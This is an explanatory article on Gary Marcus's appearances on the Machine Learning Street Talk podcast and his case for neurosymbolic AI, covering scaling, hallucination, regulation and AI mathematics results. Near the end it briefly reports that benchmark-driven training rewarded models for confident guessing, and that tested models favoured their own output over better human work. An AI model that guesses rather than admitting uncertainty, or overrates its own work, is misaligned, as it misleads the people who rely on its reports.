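# Gary Marcus on Machine Learning Street Talk

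## When has Gary Marcus appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk, and who is he?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur. For more than two decades he has argued that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, needs to be combined with other kinds of computing. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a podcast and YouTube channel that publishes long interviews with AI researchers. Marcus spoke in at least six of its releases between November 2020 and June 2025: four interviews, a filmed conference lecture and a three-way debate.

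Machine Learning Street Talk began in April 2020, when Tim Scarfe, Connor Shorten and Yannic Kilcher, who all made YouTube videos about machine learning, started a joint weekly channel. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, was a guest on an early episode and later ran the show with Scarfe. By 2022 the two were advertising it as "ridiculously technical" and promising to avoid hype "where possible". The current blurb describes the hype as "surgically removed". Episodes often last two hours or more, and the hosts assume that listeners can follow discussions of loss functions and high-dimensional geometry. They also invite guests who disagree with one another, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

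### The terms of the argument

Deep learning means training a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected computing units, on examples. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the numerical weights between the units to reduce the network's error. A large language model (LLM), such as the one inside ChatGPT, is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, usually with further training so that it follows instructions and solves problems. In a conversation at the World Science Festival, Marcus said that such models "build an approximation of how people use words". He thought it obvious that more data would improve them but would not produce artificial general intelligence.

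Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most people use the term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, described it as AI that could reason broadly, much as people do, without separate training for every task. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more data, more computing power and bigger networks are enough to achieve AGI.

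Marcus's alternative starts from symbol manipulation, which is computing with explicit variables and rules that hold for any value. Algebra (x + x = 2x for any x) and ordinary computer programs both work this way. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is a familiar mixed design that paired neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves.

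English past tenses show the difference between a learned pattern and a rule. Someone who knows *sing–sang* and *ring–rang* may guess that the past tense of the made-up verb *spling* is *splang*. That guess relies on resemblance, so it becomes less reliable the less a new verb sounds like familiar ones. The rule "add *-ed*" can be applied to any verb, however unfamiliar, so people could form *googled* without being taught it. The question underlying most of what Marcus has discussed on the show is whether a big enough network, given enough examples, ends up with something as good as the rule.

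### From child psychology to the Senate

Marcus also started with the past tense. As a doctoral student at MIT, he worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn it and why they go through a stage of saying *goed* and *breaked*. He then taught psychology at New York University, where he is now professor emeritus. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him for episode 184 of *Mindscape*, introduced him as someone who came to AI from psychology and neuroscience and who cares about how human beings think. That background explains a good deal about his criticism. He tends to judge an AI system against what a child can do with very little data, rather than against last year's system, as an engineer might.

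*The Algebraic Mind* (2001), his first book, argued that the mind needs machinery for variables and rules that the standard neural networks of the time lacked. General readers knew him better for later books on the mind, including *The Birth of the Mind* and *Kluge*, which is about the haphazard way the human mind evolved. By 2021, when he gave the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he was the author of six books. One of them, *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, applied his earlier argument to the deep-learning boom.

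Marcus also founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that used ideas from cognitive psychology to learn from sparse data. He explained this approach on the podcast The Flux. Uber bought the company in 2016. His next venture was the robotics firm Robust.AI, which he was still running when he recorded his 2021 interview with MLST. These companies gave him inside knowledge of the industry and, for some of those years, a commercial stake in the idea that deep learning alone would fall short.

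Since 2023 he has spent much more of his time on policy. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and asked for independent oversight of AI. He made the case for regulation in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Marcus, Hoffmann quotes the book's thesis that "we are not on the best path right now, either technically or morally".

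### The six recordings

| Released | Recording | Length | Other speakers | Format | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2020 | #031, "We got access to GPT-3!" | 2 h 44 min as a podcast; longer on YouTube | Tim Scarfe, Keith Duggar, Yannic Kilcher; guests Connor Leahy and Walid Saba | Special edition with separate interviews | What GPT-3 can do, and whether it is a step towards AGI |
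| 4 June 2021 | #54, "Neurosymbolic models" | 2 h 24 min | Luis Lamb; interviewers not listed | Joint interview | Limits of deep learning, neurosymbolic AI |
| 24 February 2022 | #64, "Prof. Gary Marcus 3.0" | 52 min | Interviewers not listed | Interview | Machine consciousness, abstraction, extrapolation, scaling |
| 17 August 2024 | Keynote at the AGI-24 conference | 1 h 12 min | Ben Goertzel, who introduced him | Filmed lecture with questions | Unreliable AI, the AI business, hybrid systems, regulation |
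| 24 September 2024 | "Taming Silicon Valley" | 1 h 57 min | Tim Scarfe | Interview | Flaws of chatbots, harms to society, regulation |
| 24 June 2025 | "Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI" | 2 h 7 min | Daniel Kokotajlo, Dan Hendrycks | Three-way debate | When AGI will arrive, and what to do about its risks |

Marcus shares the 2020 special with two other guests and a long series of experiments on GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, which the hosts had just got access to. Three months earlier, he and Davis had written that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". His interview runs from 1:02:47 to 1:29:11, a little over 26 minutes out of nearly four hours, according to the chapter list for Machine Learning Talk's *We Got Access To GPT-3!*, a repost of the YouTube version. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open-source research group EleutherAI, spoke for about an hour. He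 took scaling far more seriously than Marcus did, and had said on the show earlier that month that AGI was close. Walid Saba, a specialist in language understanding, was a fierce critic of the whole approach.

The special also probably explains why the February 2022 interview has "3.0" in its title. Between May 2021 and that date, MLST released only one other episode with Marcus's name in the title, so the 2022 interview would be his third if the November 2020 recording is counted. The hosts did use version numbers for returning guests. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, whom they first interviewed in December 2020, came back as "2.0" in March 2022, and so did the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, a guest in January 2021. But they didn't always count every appearance. Saba got his "2.0" in the same month after at least three earlier appearances, some of them shared with other people. Another Marcus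 recording could exist only on YouTube, but the numbering can be explained without one.

In the Christmas edition of 27 December 2020 (#035), Scarfe, Duggar, Kilcher and Alex Stenlake went through their favourite moments from an AI event that Marcus had run in Montreal. Its speakers included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Marcus was not a guest on the episode, but about three minutes of it deal with his own remarks on reasoning.

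People on the show have argued with Marcus at greater length than that in his absence. Scarfe spent the first 15 minutes of a March 2022 episode dissecting Marcus's article "Deep learning has hit a wall". In December 2022 Saba, who had been so hard on language models two years before, returned to say he had changed his mind about them and about sceptics like Marcus. On 25 August 2024, eight days after releasing Marcus's keynote, MLST released an interview with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that includes a 17-minute chapter titled "Gary Marcus". Domingos opposes any regulation of AI, a view nearly opposite to Marcus's.

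Marcus has appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk at least six times. The show released 100 episodes from 1 October 2024 to 2 November 2026, and only the 2025 debate has his name in the title. The period from mid-2022 to September 2024 is less certain because the available episode list is a selection of about 100 from the show's first five years. Titles can also leave out people who appear. An April 2022 special on emergence features seven people besides the hosts, but its title names only one of them.

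### What the record can support

The hosts' notes are the main written guide to the 2021 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *#54 Gary Marcus and Luis Lamb*. In them, the hosts introduce Lamb as a researcher on combining logic with neural networks who was also secretary of innovation for the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. He had recently published *Neurosymbolic AI: the third wave*, a survey of twenty years of work in the field. The topics they list include Sutton's "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with lots of computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. The notes don't include chapter times or the name of whoever asked the questions. Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher were the regulars in those years, but they were not necessarily all at this interview.

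Chapter times exist for the 2022 interview and both 2024 recordings. They are good evidence of how long each subject took, but not of what Marcus said about it or how much of the talking Scarfe did. The longest chapter in 2022, at more than 23 of the 52 minutes, is headed "Slightly conscious". Two weeks before the interview's release, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had written on Twitter that today's large neural networks might be slightly conscious. Scaling laws, the subject people now associate with Marcus's forecasts, got five and a half minutes, and extrapolation got four and a half. The 2022 interview has no chapter on regulation, but in the September 2024 interview, regulation, copyright, social harms and catastrophic risk take up 49 of the 117 minutes.

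The hosts' summaries are less direct evidence of what Marcus said. The hosts wrote them to attract listeners, and the 2024 summaries also promoted *Taming Silicon Valley*, with a pre-order link in the August keynote notes and a purchase link in the September notes. The summaries can support a statement that Marcus criticised the reliability of language models or called for an AI agency, but not a quotation. The date and length in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Gary Marcus' keynote at AGI-24* (2024) match those on a Swedish podcast directory, and the chapter list has Marcus speaking from 5:17 until the questions begin at 54:38. Goertzel, who has championed the idea of AGI for decades, introduced him and returned at the end to give his own view on whether a slump in AI was coming.

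The 2025 debate needs the most care because three people with different forecasts were answering one another, and a summary can easily confuse who held which view. The episode is called "Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI" on the podcast feed and "Explosive AI Timeline Predictions" on YouTube. Either title would suggest to a casual browser that all three speakers, even Marcus, expected AGI very soon. Speakers can also misremember facts on air. After a September 2023 episode with the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, the show corrected Scarfe's statement that GPT-4 had scored about 60% on a reasoning test. The real result was about 10%, from an older model.

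## Why did Marcus say that deep learning alone would not be enough?

Marcus argues that deep learning alone is not enough because a neural network can learn to answer cases that resemble its training examples without learning the rule behind them. He discussed this claim and a proposed remedy on Machine Learning Street Talk in June 2021, and returned to the claim there in February 2022. The hosts' notes don't record his answers, so this section takes the arguments from what he and his opponents wrote.

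### The case for hybrids

The notes for the 2021 interview introduce Marcus through his 2020 paper, *The Next Decade in AI*, which called for a hybrid architecture, a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning, and internal models of the world that a system updates as events unfold. His examples came from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In one, someone has dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and hasn't collected them, and GPT-2 gave their location as "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Each answer was the right kind of thing, a place or a number, but GPT-2 had no reliable record of where the clothes were or how many frogs were on the log.

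Ordinary programs keep such records easily, by symbol manipulation. But symbol manipulation alone doesn't explain learning, so Marcus wanted to combine it with deep learning rather than go back to hand-written rules. In a Carnegie Council interview between his two appearances on the show, he complained that researchers were using massive databases as a proxy for understanding, and "not a very good proxy".

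Luis Lamb, the other guest, came to a similar view from logic. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez and Lamb (2020) wrote that neural networks at the time could represent propositional logic, which deals in whole statements, but only fragments of first-order logic, which has variables. "Ann is an ancestor of Carl" is a proposition. "If x is an ancestor of y, and y of z, then x is an ancestor of z" holds for any three people, but a network typically learns it one set of people at a time. They described one remedy, Logic Tensor Networks, which writes logical rules into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, so that breaking a rule counts as an error. Looser designs connect a network to a separate reasoning program. Garcez and Lamb had worked on tighter integration for two decades, but they conceded that looser designs may work better for a practical problem.

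The hosts' notes also name two opposing positions. One is Sutton's "bitter lesson", drawn from seventy years of AI research, that computing power beats built-in human knowledge. Marcus replied in his 2020 paper that Sutton's examples were games, object classification and speech recognition, which are all closed domains, while common sense is open-ended. His example was the Apollo 13 crew's air filter, a one-off problem that no amount of practice at Go would prepare a system to solve.

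"Reward is Enough", a paper that Sutton had just published with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, extended the case for general methods. It suggested that an agent that got good enough at maximising reward in a rich environment would develop perception, language and the other abilities of intelligence, because those abilities help it earn reward. Tom Zahavy of DeepMind had told Machine Learning Street Talk much the same in March 2021. But a learner only receives reward, or any other training signal, in the situations it has been in. In the 1990s, Marcus had used a network with four inputs to study what a learner does in other situations.

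### The network that couldn't copy odd numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, first made the argument, and he was still making it on the show in 2025. The fullest account is in Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. A small network has to return whatever binary number it receives: 1010 in, 1010 out. All its training examples are even numbers, so the last digit is always 0. In the 2020 version of the example, the training set is 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and these are typical results:

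| Test input | What people answer | What the network answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The cause is in the arithmetic of backpropagation, the standard training method. After each example, the training program changes the weight of a connection by

Δw = η × δ × x

where x is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection, δ is the error signal at the unit where it ends, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. If x is 0, so is the change. The last input was 0 in every example, so its weights stayed at the random values they started with.

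The output units also pose a problem, because training adjusts the weights into each one according to that unit's error alone. The last output unit made no errors if it always answered 0, and the first three units' success at copying doesn't carry over to it. Marcus found that sharing a middle layer didn't solve this, and neither did adding more layers or making them bigger. He stressed that the network's inference is mathematically sound, since a final 1 never occurs in its training data, but people don't make that inference.

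Marcus argued that deep learning alone would not be enough partly because even babies seem to have learning mechanisms it lacks. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences with one pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*, and then tested them on new syllables. The infants paid attention longer to sentences that broke the pattern (*wo fe fe*) than to ones that kept it (*wo fe wo*). In an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, he asked why anyone would build AI without mechanisms that infants have.

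Jeff Elman, whose language networks were among Marcus's targets, thought the failure was harmless. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, he compared the network to kittens raised without horizontal stripes, whose brains fail to develop cells that respond to them. An input that has never been active is like a sense the animal never got to use. He added that the infants in the experiment had been hearing sounds all their lives. Elman also showed that networks can fill some gaps in their training. His network had never seen "boy" as the object of a verb, but after 10,000 training steps it predicted "boy" in that position, because the word was otherwise used like "girl" and "Bob".

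One of Marcus's simulations is hard to reconcile with the kitten comparison. He trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers (1110 becomes 0001), then trained it to copy numbers using only the even ones. The inversion training had included plenty of numbers ending in 1, but the network still couldn't copy 1111.

Marcus acknowledged that some designs avoid this problem. If a single unit represents the entire number and connects to the output with a weight of 1.0, the network copies every number correctly, but it can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers. He also allowed that the problem might be avoided by a learning rule that uses more than local information, or by a network with an explicit mechanism for tying variables to values.

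Sharing weights also avoids the problem, and it matters more for current AI. Marcus attributed the failure to the lack of anything making the network handle every digit in the same way, which weight sharing does. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Transformers, the networks inside LLMs, share weights across positions too. Thomas Lux, a researcher at Meta, discussed this on Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2022. According to the chapter titles, networks extrapolate only when their designers build in the ability to do so, with convolutional networks extrapolating across shifts in position and transformers across reorderings. So Marcus's proof, which concerns older networks, doesn't apply to LLMs as it stands.

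### From consciousness to self-driving cars

The February 2022 interview opened with Ilya Sutskever's remark that large networks might be slightly conscious. Four months later, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Marcus wrote in an essay called "Nonsense on Stilts" that LaMDA and GPT-3 only match patterns in human language, and that their sentences don't mean anything. That is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's statements about its feelings. It doesn't show that a network has no feelings, because showing that would require a theory of consciousness.

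The chapter on "abstract, compositional models" is closer to his main argument. In a compositional system, the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement, so anyone who understands "Dweezil is the sibling of Moon" also knows that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil. Marcus had used this example in *The Algebraic Mind* to criticize an early network of Geoffrey Hinton's, which represented each person with a separate unit and so had to learn each direction separately. LLMs still had this problem in 2023, when Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models they had trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer with A when asked about B.

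The hosts paired self-driving cars with "algebraic reasoning". There is no end to the unusual situations a car can meet on the road, and one of Marcus's examples in 2020 was a vision system that recognised school buses but missed one lying on its side in the snow. Companies have since put driverless cars on the streets of several American cities, so unusual situations have been less of a barrier than they seemed in 2022.

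### Two meanings of extrapolation

Seven weeks before Marcus's interview, the show spent most of an episode on whether a network that recognises a new photograph is extrapolating, with Yann LeCun and his Facebook colleague Randall Balestriero as guests. According to the hosts' notes, LeCun thought it "specious" to say that networks interpolate, because in high dimensions everything is extrapolation. The hosts wrote that the discussion had completely changed how they thought about neural networks.

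*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation and extrapolation geometrically. Each training example is a point in space, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points; on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Handling a new example is interpolation if the example falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

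With many dimensions, almost all new points land outside the hull. If points are scattered evenly through a ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. At d = 100 that is about eleven trillion, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Using the features a network has learned instead of the raw pixels does not help. With just 30 of the 512 features from a trained image network, Balestriero and his co-authors found that about 1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were inside the hull. Because networks do very well on such pictures, the researchers concluded that extrapolation does not prevent good performance.

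*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) disputes the definition because images often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Balestriero and his co-authors had anticipated that objection and showed that even data on a one-dimensional curve can fall outside the hull. For example, a new point on a circle between two close neighbours lies outside any polygon drawn through the other points, so their definition counts it as extrapolation, though most people would call it filling a gap.

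Marcus means something different by extrapolation. In his copying task, the training space is the set of numbers ending in 0, so 1100 is inside it and 1111 is outside. Both are corners of a four-dimensional cube, and a corner always lies outside the hull of the other corners. By LeCun's definition, the network extrapolates in both cases, although it gets the first right and the second wrong. LeCun's argument refutes the claim that networks work only because new data fall inside the hull. It doesn't answer Marcus's example, because lying outside the hull doesn't distinguish the numbers the network copies correctly from those it gets wrong.

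### Scaling laws and the wall

Scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to experimental results. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls by about 5% each time the number of weights doubles, provided there is enough data and computing power. The references for the 2022 interview include two findings that favour bigger models and longer training. In "double descent", error on new cases rises as a network grows and then falls again. In "grokking", a small network memorises its examples and, much later in training, suddenly starts getting new ones right. But the grokking experiments used arithmetic tables with some entries missing, and Marcus already agreed that networks can fill this sort of gap, where the symbols are familiar.

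Two weeks after the interview came out, Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. Changelog's *What would it take for artificial intelligence to make real progress?* quotes its opening, which recalls Hinton's 2016 advice to "stop training radiologists now". Marcus wrote that by 2022 no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning. Ladd, in *Review 18*, summarised the complaint that deep learning was widely used for low-risk tasks but rarely for dangerous ones. Marcus also said that the so-called scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law might, and that predicting words better is not the same as understanding them.

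Marcus had asked four years earlier, in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, whether the field was approaching a wall. He introduced the question with a quotation from the Google engineer François Chollet about diminishing returns in vision and speech.

Scarfe opened episode #70 with a 15-minute critique of the *Nautilus* article, nine days after it was published, and then introduced that week's guest, the YouTuber Letitia Parcalabescu. Machine Learning Street Talk's notes don't list his objections, but they show that the episode wasn't hostile to symbols, since later chapters are called "the world runs on symbols" and "it's good to have both approaches to machine intelligence".

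If the article is read as a forecast that progress was about to stall, it was soon proved wrong. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that. Marcus rejects that reading. In a 2026 post on X, which traeai reproduced, he said the article had claimed "completely explicitly" that deep learning would need symbolic methods as a supplement. The article did claim that, but he also chose the title, and the article suggested that scaling might already be reaching diminishing returns.

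### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics is a demanding test of his view because a theorem has to hold for every case, including those nobody has tried. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

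By July, the Anthropic model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map. Checking such a counterexample takes only routine algebra, but Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought brute force was highly unlikely to find one. A conventional program that tries one formula after another is therefore a poor explanation of the result.

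The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended much more on symbolic software. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. There is no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. People also did a good deal of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge steering the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

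The 377 results that OpenAI released in October needed far less guidance. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of them came from a single prompt. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the method, including whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean checked it afterwards, or the two worked back and forth. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can verify answers, "with no generality whatsoever".

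Marcus's question about the method is fair, but the results count against his stronger claims. In 2020 he predicted that systems without rich internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right without understanding what was going on. The Jacobian counterexample doesn't look like the work of a larger GPT-2, however much software surrounded the model, because a checker can reject a bad proof but something still has to come up with a good one.

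### Are today's systems neurosymbolic?

Marcus thinks 2026 has proved him right. His main evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, nested up to twelve levels deep, and called it classical symbolic AI. In May he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around the language model. He wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

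One reply is that a tool is not part of the mind that uses it. In a July 2025 Hacker News discussion that NotInOurNames started, a commenter wrote, "I don't consider myself to be symbolic, even though I also use python". Another accused Marcus of retreating after years of calling LLMs the wrong approach, and of now claiming only that they need code interpreters.

The charge that Marcus has changed his criteria is partly unfair. His 2020 paper already counted Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids, and Claude Code clearly qualifies by that standard. But the standard is so loose that it admits almost any useful product with a neural network in it. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the field a "broad church". The design Marcus argued for in 2020 also had structured knowledge and explicit models of the world, and he concedes that those parts have yet to arrive. The software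 matters, but so does the stronger model that scaling produced, since GPT-2 would be useless in the same half a million lines of code. The leaked code can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Systems in which the symbolic part does some of the reasoning provide better evidence for hybrids. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe their program, which has no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning problems. When they combined it with the previous year's winning neural entry, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they report was higher than either program scored alone. Contest entries run on modest hardware, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

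LeCun denies that networks need any special mechanism for symbols ("Absolutely not!" he told *Communications of the ACM*), though he agrees that deep learning has to learn to reason. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (Smolensky, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens inside networks. Replacing the process that produces a network's internal vectors with an equation describing a symbolic structure left the network's behaviour much the same. This worked for LLMs in arithmetic, logic, code and language, and editing the structures changed the models' behaviour predictably.

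That partly supports Marcus. *The Algebraic Mind* allowed that a network might implement symbol manipulation, and discussed an earlier scheme of Smolensky's for doing it. But Marcus doubted that ordinary training would produce such a network, and nobody had built these structures in.

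## What did Marcus say in 2024 about unreliable chatbots, the AI business and regulation?

In 2024 Marcus argued on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) that chatbots would keep making things up, that investors had overvalued the companies selling them, and that governments should regulate AI. He made these claims in his August keynote, which MLST billed as the first of two parts, and repeated many of them in the September interview. He made the same arguments in detail elsewhere, especially in a long conversation that Hendrix published in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), two days before MLST released its interview.

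### Why chatbots make things up

One of Marcus's examples of a hallucination, a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact, was a pet chicken he never had. According to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings*, Tim Spalding asked ChatGPT to write a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet, and it invented a chicken named Henrietta. Marcus guessed that she came from *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, a children's book illustrated by Gary Oswalt. Nobody can confirm this, but it illustrates his explanation of hallucinations, which is that training breaks a huge amount of text into small pieces and the model combines pieces that are statistically likely to belong together. The model keeps no record of where each piece came from, so it can attach a detail about one Gary to another.

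Marcus thinks LLMs lack a world model, the kind of constantly updated internal record he had asked for in 2020. In mid-2025, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he gave the example of an ant, which keeps track of its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. A customer database is another example. A program with such a model can check a statement against it, but nobody can point to the place in an LLM that stores all its information about one person. ChatGPT described Marcus's friend Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British, even though Wikipedia correctly says he was born in Los Angeles.

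Chess is his clearest case because the rules are fixed and widely published. ChatGPT can play sensible opening moves, since the same ones occur in thousands of recorded games. By the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, so a player has to keep track of the pieces, and Marcus says this is where the illegal moves start. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but its queen made an illegal jump in a game a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher also got o3, a later OpenAI model, to make an illegal move after four moves in one case and six in another.

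Marcus explained errors in pictures the same way. A friend asked ChatGPT to draw a dog upside down and got a puppy with five legs. Marcus's point was that a system with knowledge of what dogs are normally like would have caught the error. He was less critical of using LLMs for coding. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he called LLMs "auto-complete on steroids" but listed coding among the uses where an occasional error doesn't matter much.

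Marcus overstated parts of this argument. He wrote in 2025 that, as far as he knew, the only solid evidence of a full world model inside such a system came from the board game Othello. A year earlier, Adam Karvonen had trained a small language model on only written records of chess games, and could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. Editing that internal board changed the model's moves. So learning to predict text can produce a model of a chessboard, although ChatGPT's illegal moves suggest that its board model was poor or that it didn't use the model reliably. Marcus also told Hendrix that chatbots couldn't check Wikipedia or search the web, but Microsoft's chatbot had been searching the web since early 2023. By mid-2025 he was calling web search a partial workaround.

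Scott Alexander made a more basic objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He doubted that people have tidy world models either, and thought they have messy patterns of thought that, when working well, come close to a world model. If he is right, a chatbot's silly mistakes show that its patterns are worse than ours, and more training might improve them.

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and other OpenAI researchers offered another explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They pointed out that most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses. OpenAI illustrated this with two small models and a quiz of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer and got 75% of the questions wrong. The newer one, from the GPT-5 family, declined about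 half the questions and got only 26% wrong, with slightly fewer right answers than o4-mini. This counts against the idea that a language model has no usable way to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. But a model that gets a quarter of the questions wrong still needs checking, and Marcus's claim in Mind Matters' *Another Warning That the AI Bubble Is Near Bursting…* (2024) was that hallucinations in such systems had "no principled solution".

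### Did the models get better?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, complained in February 2025 that Marcus was denying abilities that models already had. Marcus had published problems that GPT-2 couldn't solve, and later ones that GPT-3 couldn't, and each time a newer model solved most of them. More recently, he had asked ChatGPT for tables of facts about US states, found mistakes, and called the excitement over AGI the madness of crowds. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran a model from May 2024. Todd gave similar requests to o1, which cost $20 a month, and saw none of those mistakes. The two later talked on X and, by Todd's account, smoothed things over a little.

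Marcus had answered a similar charge from the journalist Casey Newton two months earlier. Mind Matters (2024) quotes him distinguishing between "improving on a specific example and failing on a general class of errors". He suspected that his published examples had ended up in the training data. River-crossing puzzles illustrate this distinction. Chatbots could solve the famous one, in which the goat mustn't be left with the cabbage. But when someone asked how a man and a woman with a boat could cross a river, a chatbot had the man cross first, leave the boat there and swim back, whereas Marcus's ten-year-old daughter said they should both get in the boat.

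The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test with examples that either side picks afterwards. Paid work is a better test because the tasks are varied and Marcus didn't choose them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

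That is hard to reconcile with the stagnation Marcus described in 2024. He told Hendrix that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and that nothing in the two years since had significantly solved the problems of reasoning and hallucination. In the month of that interview, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the later progress came from this kind of training. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) accordingly limited his claim to "pure scaling", on which he thought investors had spent about half a trillion dollars. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it tells us less about what AI companies can achieve.

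Marcus has a stronger case on reliability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference is a poor judge of its own mistakes, and Marcus had said in 2024 that most uses would need "a human in the loop". The best agent can now do about two in five freelance projects well enough, but someone still has to check its work to find out which ones.

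### The crash that Marcus expected in 2024

Marcus's economic argument follows from his technical one. If customers can't trust a chatbot's answers, they will pay for it only where mistakes matter little, and the income won't cover the enormous cost of building it. He had already applied this argument to OpenAI in an essay for Communications of the ACM, when investors valued the company at $29 billion. He and the technology investor Roger McNamee could think of only one use, web search, that seemed economically compelling, and Marcus saw no reason to expect a fix for hallucination soon.

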